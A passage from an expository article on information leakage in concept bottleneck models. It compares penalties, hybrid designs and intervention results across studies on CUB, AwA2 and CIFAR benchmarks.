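| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the robot-arm images, the listed concepts carry little information about the target, an object's shape. The ordinary model still predicted it almost perfectly, so most of its accuracy must have come from leaked information. Two other designs that block the leak at a later step scored about 24%, which suggests that the concepts alone can support roughly that accuracy.

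The ordinary model also kept information that the task didn't need, such as the arm's vertical position, and even the weakest penalty removed this completely. But on CIFAR-10 the strongest penalty barely reduced the hidden information, and Almudévar's group acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult when images vary a lot. The evidence for the remedy is therefore much stronger for synthetic images than for photographs.

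This penalty makes interventions better defined, because "yes" now has a known value of +3. In ordinary models, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error, presumably because each correction overwrote leaked information that the second network relied on. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its score for tumour grade might also encode signs that the cancer has spread, so a doctor who corrected the grade would also change the model's information about the spread.

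### Penalising every bit about the input

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) applied the information bottleneck to the whole concept layer by penalizing I(X;Ĉ), all the information that the concept scores carry about the image. They tested two versions of the penalty, one based on a bound and the other on a direct estimate, in six families of concept model and on three datasets. Some of the accuracies are below.

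| Dataset and model | No penalty | Bound | Estimate | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, IntCEM | 0.759 | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.919 |
| CUB, hard and independent | 0.644 | 0.689 | 0.691 | 0.919 |
| AwA2, hard and independent | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.834 | 0.893 |
| AwA2, autoregressive | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.879 | 0.893 |
| aPY (everyday objects), soft and joint | 0.797 | 0.850 | 0.860 | 0.866 |

IntCEM represents each concept with vectors, and its training includes corrected concepts. The autoregressive model predicts concepts one at a time, so each prediction can depend on earlier ones.

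Every family improved on CUB. On AwA2, most of the changes were small, and several were losses. For IntCEM, the penalty closed about an eighth of the gap to the black box on CUB, but the size of that gap depends heavily on which black box is used. The unconstrained models in the studies by Koh's and Almudévar's groups correctly classified 82.5% and 77.4% of the same kind of photographs, well below this black box's 91.9%.

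Leakage also fell. On CUB, the Oracle Impurity Score went from 8.74 to about 6.1 for IntCEM and from 4.69 to about 2.0 for a jointly trained soft model. But Parisini's group found that this score is well above zero even in models that can't leak by construction, and that it varies a lot when repeated on the same model. It also measures only inter-concept leakage.

It isn't clear that compression caused these improvements. When Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information in the layers, the ordinary concept models had sometimes compressed the image more than the penalised ones. They suggest that the ordinary models "over-compress" and lose useful features. They also tried six penalty strengths and got inconclusive results. If removing information caused the improvements, we would expect the amount removed to matter.

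There is also a theoretical reason to prefer the narrower penalty. The information a unit carries about the image has two parts:

I(X;Zⱼ) = I(Cⱼ;Zⱼ) + I(X;Zⱼ|Cⱼ)

The first part is information about the concept, and the second is everything else. A penalty on the total applies equally to a bit about wing colour and a leaked bit, so the concept loss has to preserve the information about wing colour. Almudévar's penalty applies only to the second part.

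### The price of a strict limit

The same kind of sum shows what a model gives up by not leaking. If the concepts can be read from the image, then

I(Y;X) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X|C)

A strict concept layer can pass on at most I(Y;C), the information about the target that the concepts contain. It loses I(Y;X|C), the information about the target that is in the image but not in the concepts. If the four-species model had only the concept "black wings", this loss would be 1 bit, and no strict model could be right more than half the time. Whether people accept leakage depends largely on how big they expect this loss to be.

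For the full CUB dataset, Koh's group gave each species a fixed set of attributes by majority vote. Parisini's group found that a network trained on the correct attribute labels identifies every bird's species correctly, so the independent model's 24.0% error must come from misjudging attributes. It gets 3.4% of them wrong, or about four of the 112 in each photograph.

That part of the accuracy loss can be reduced without a leak, and when the list of concepts is complete, a strict model can even beat a leaky one. Standard models predict each attribute separately, even though a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too. Park's model groups birds into typical combinations of attributes and passes on only yes-or-no concepts. It was 72.4% accurate on CUB, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary hard model and 67.5% for a soft one using the same image network. After a person corrected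 five concepts, its accuracy rose to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for the ordinary hard model. In the shuffling test on CIFAR-100, Park's model scored no better than chance.

### Leaking on purpose

Complete concept lists are rare outside of benchmarks. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concepts are expensive to label and that it is hard to know in advance which ones a task will need. If the list is incomplete, a model has to get the missing information elsewhere or be inaccurate, and people are unlikely to use an inaccurate model.

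The main experiment kept only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A strict, independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts and 500 extra unlabeled units identified 73.3%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.9% for the strict model and 93.7% for the hybrid.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation has to split into a part that an intervention changes, C̄ᵢ, and a residual, Rᵢ. Writing R for all the residuals together, the first condition is sufficiency:

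I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

The residuals supply the task information that the concepts lack. The second condition is localisation:

I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ)

where the subscript −i means all the other concepts. It requires the part that a person can change to be as informative about the target as the real concept would be. If the residual also contained the wing colour, the model could ignore a person's correction.

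To encourage this, training adds a loss equal to the model's error when every listed concept is set to its true value. Under certain assumptions, minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising the residuals' information about the target, given the concepts. Localisation has no similar proof, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it follows from neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions, since using the concept values they receive is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

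With the extra loss, corrections steadily improved the accuracy of a hybrid model this large, which had hardly responded to them without it. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the strict model was with all 22 concepts corrected.

The hybrid also seemed to use the concepts in much the same way as the strict model. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the final layer. On average, the hybrid and strict models shared 4.31 of the five. Two strict models with different random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the strict model.

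This is good evidence that the hybrid does not ignore its concepts, but weak evidence of how much it relies on its unlabelled units. Five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and the size of a weight depends on the scale of the unit it multiplies. The accuracies are more informative, because at least 25.7% of all birds are ones that the hybrid gets right and the strict model gets wrong. These birds make up more than a third of the hybrid's correct answers. Since the two models predict the concepts about equally well, most of the hybrid's correct answers on these birds probably depend on the unlabelled units.

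### Whether being correctable is enough

Espinosa Zarlenga objects that critics of leakage rarely say which definition of interpretability it violates. The hybrid matches or beats the strict model on the field's usual measures, which are task accuracy, concept accuracy and response to corrections.

One of the paper's own experiments suggests that response to corrections is too weak a standard. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary opaque network, picked 22 neurons near its output, and sometimes replaced their values with the true concept values during training. No loss trained these neurons to predict the concepts, but the network still learned to respond well to corrections of concepts such as wing colour. The neurons predicted the concepts with an AUC of 80.8%, much worse than the strict model's 93.9%, and nothing forced the network's prediction to pass through them. They are therefore a poor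 guide to what the network does without corrections.

Models trained with corrections can also improve for the wrong reason when corrected. A concept embedding model has two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Parisini's group found that on CUB and one synthetic dataset, but not on their other three datasets, the vector matching the true label carried more information about the target than the other. Choosing "black wings" then helps partly because the chosen vector carries more information about the species. They conclude that a bad response to corrections proves leakage, but a good response doesn't rule it out. Earlier work had found that such models stay about as accurate on CUB when 90% of their concepts are removed, which is hard to explain if their predictions depend mainly on the named concepts.

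Legibility requires more, because a person must be able to predict the model's behaviour from the meanings of its units. The strict model is legible at the final step, since its answer depends only on the 22 concepts, even when that answer is wrong. The hybrid can give different answers for two birds with identical concept scores, because it also uses 500 unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a strict model's predictions either. But such a list does explain the strict model's answer, even though it doesn't fully explain the bird's actual species.

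The hybrid is still the better choice for someone who mainly wants accurate answers and a way to correct them, such as a birdwatcher who can see the wings more clearly than the camera image shows them. It is less suitable for an auditor who needs to know that only the labelled concepts affected a decision, and Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked shortcuts could be unfair or stop working on new data. Steerling-8B's unlabelled concepts and residual are a similar compromise. Removing the unlabelled parts and measuring the remaining performance would be as useful a test for the hybrid as for Steerling.
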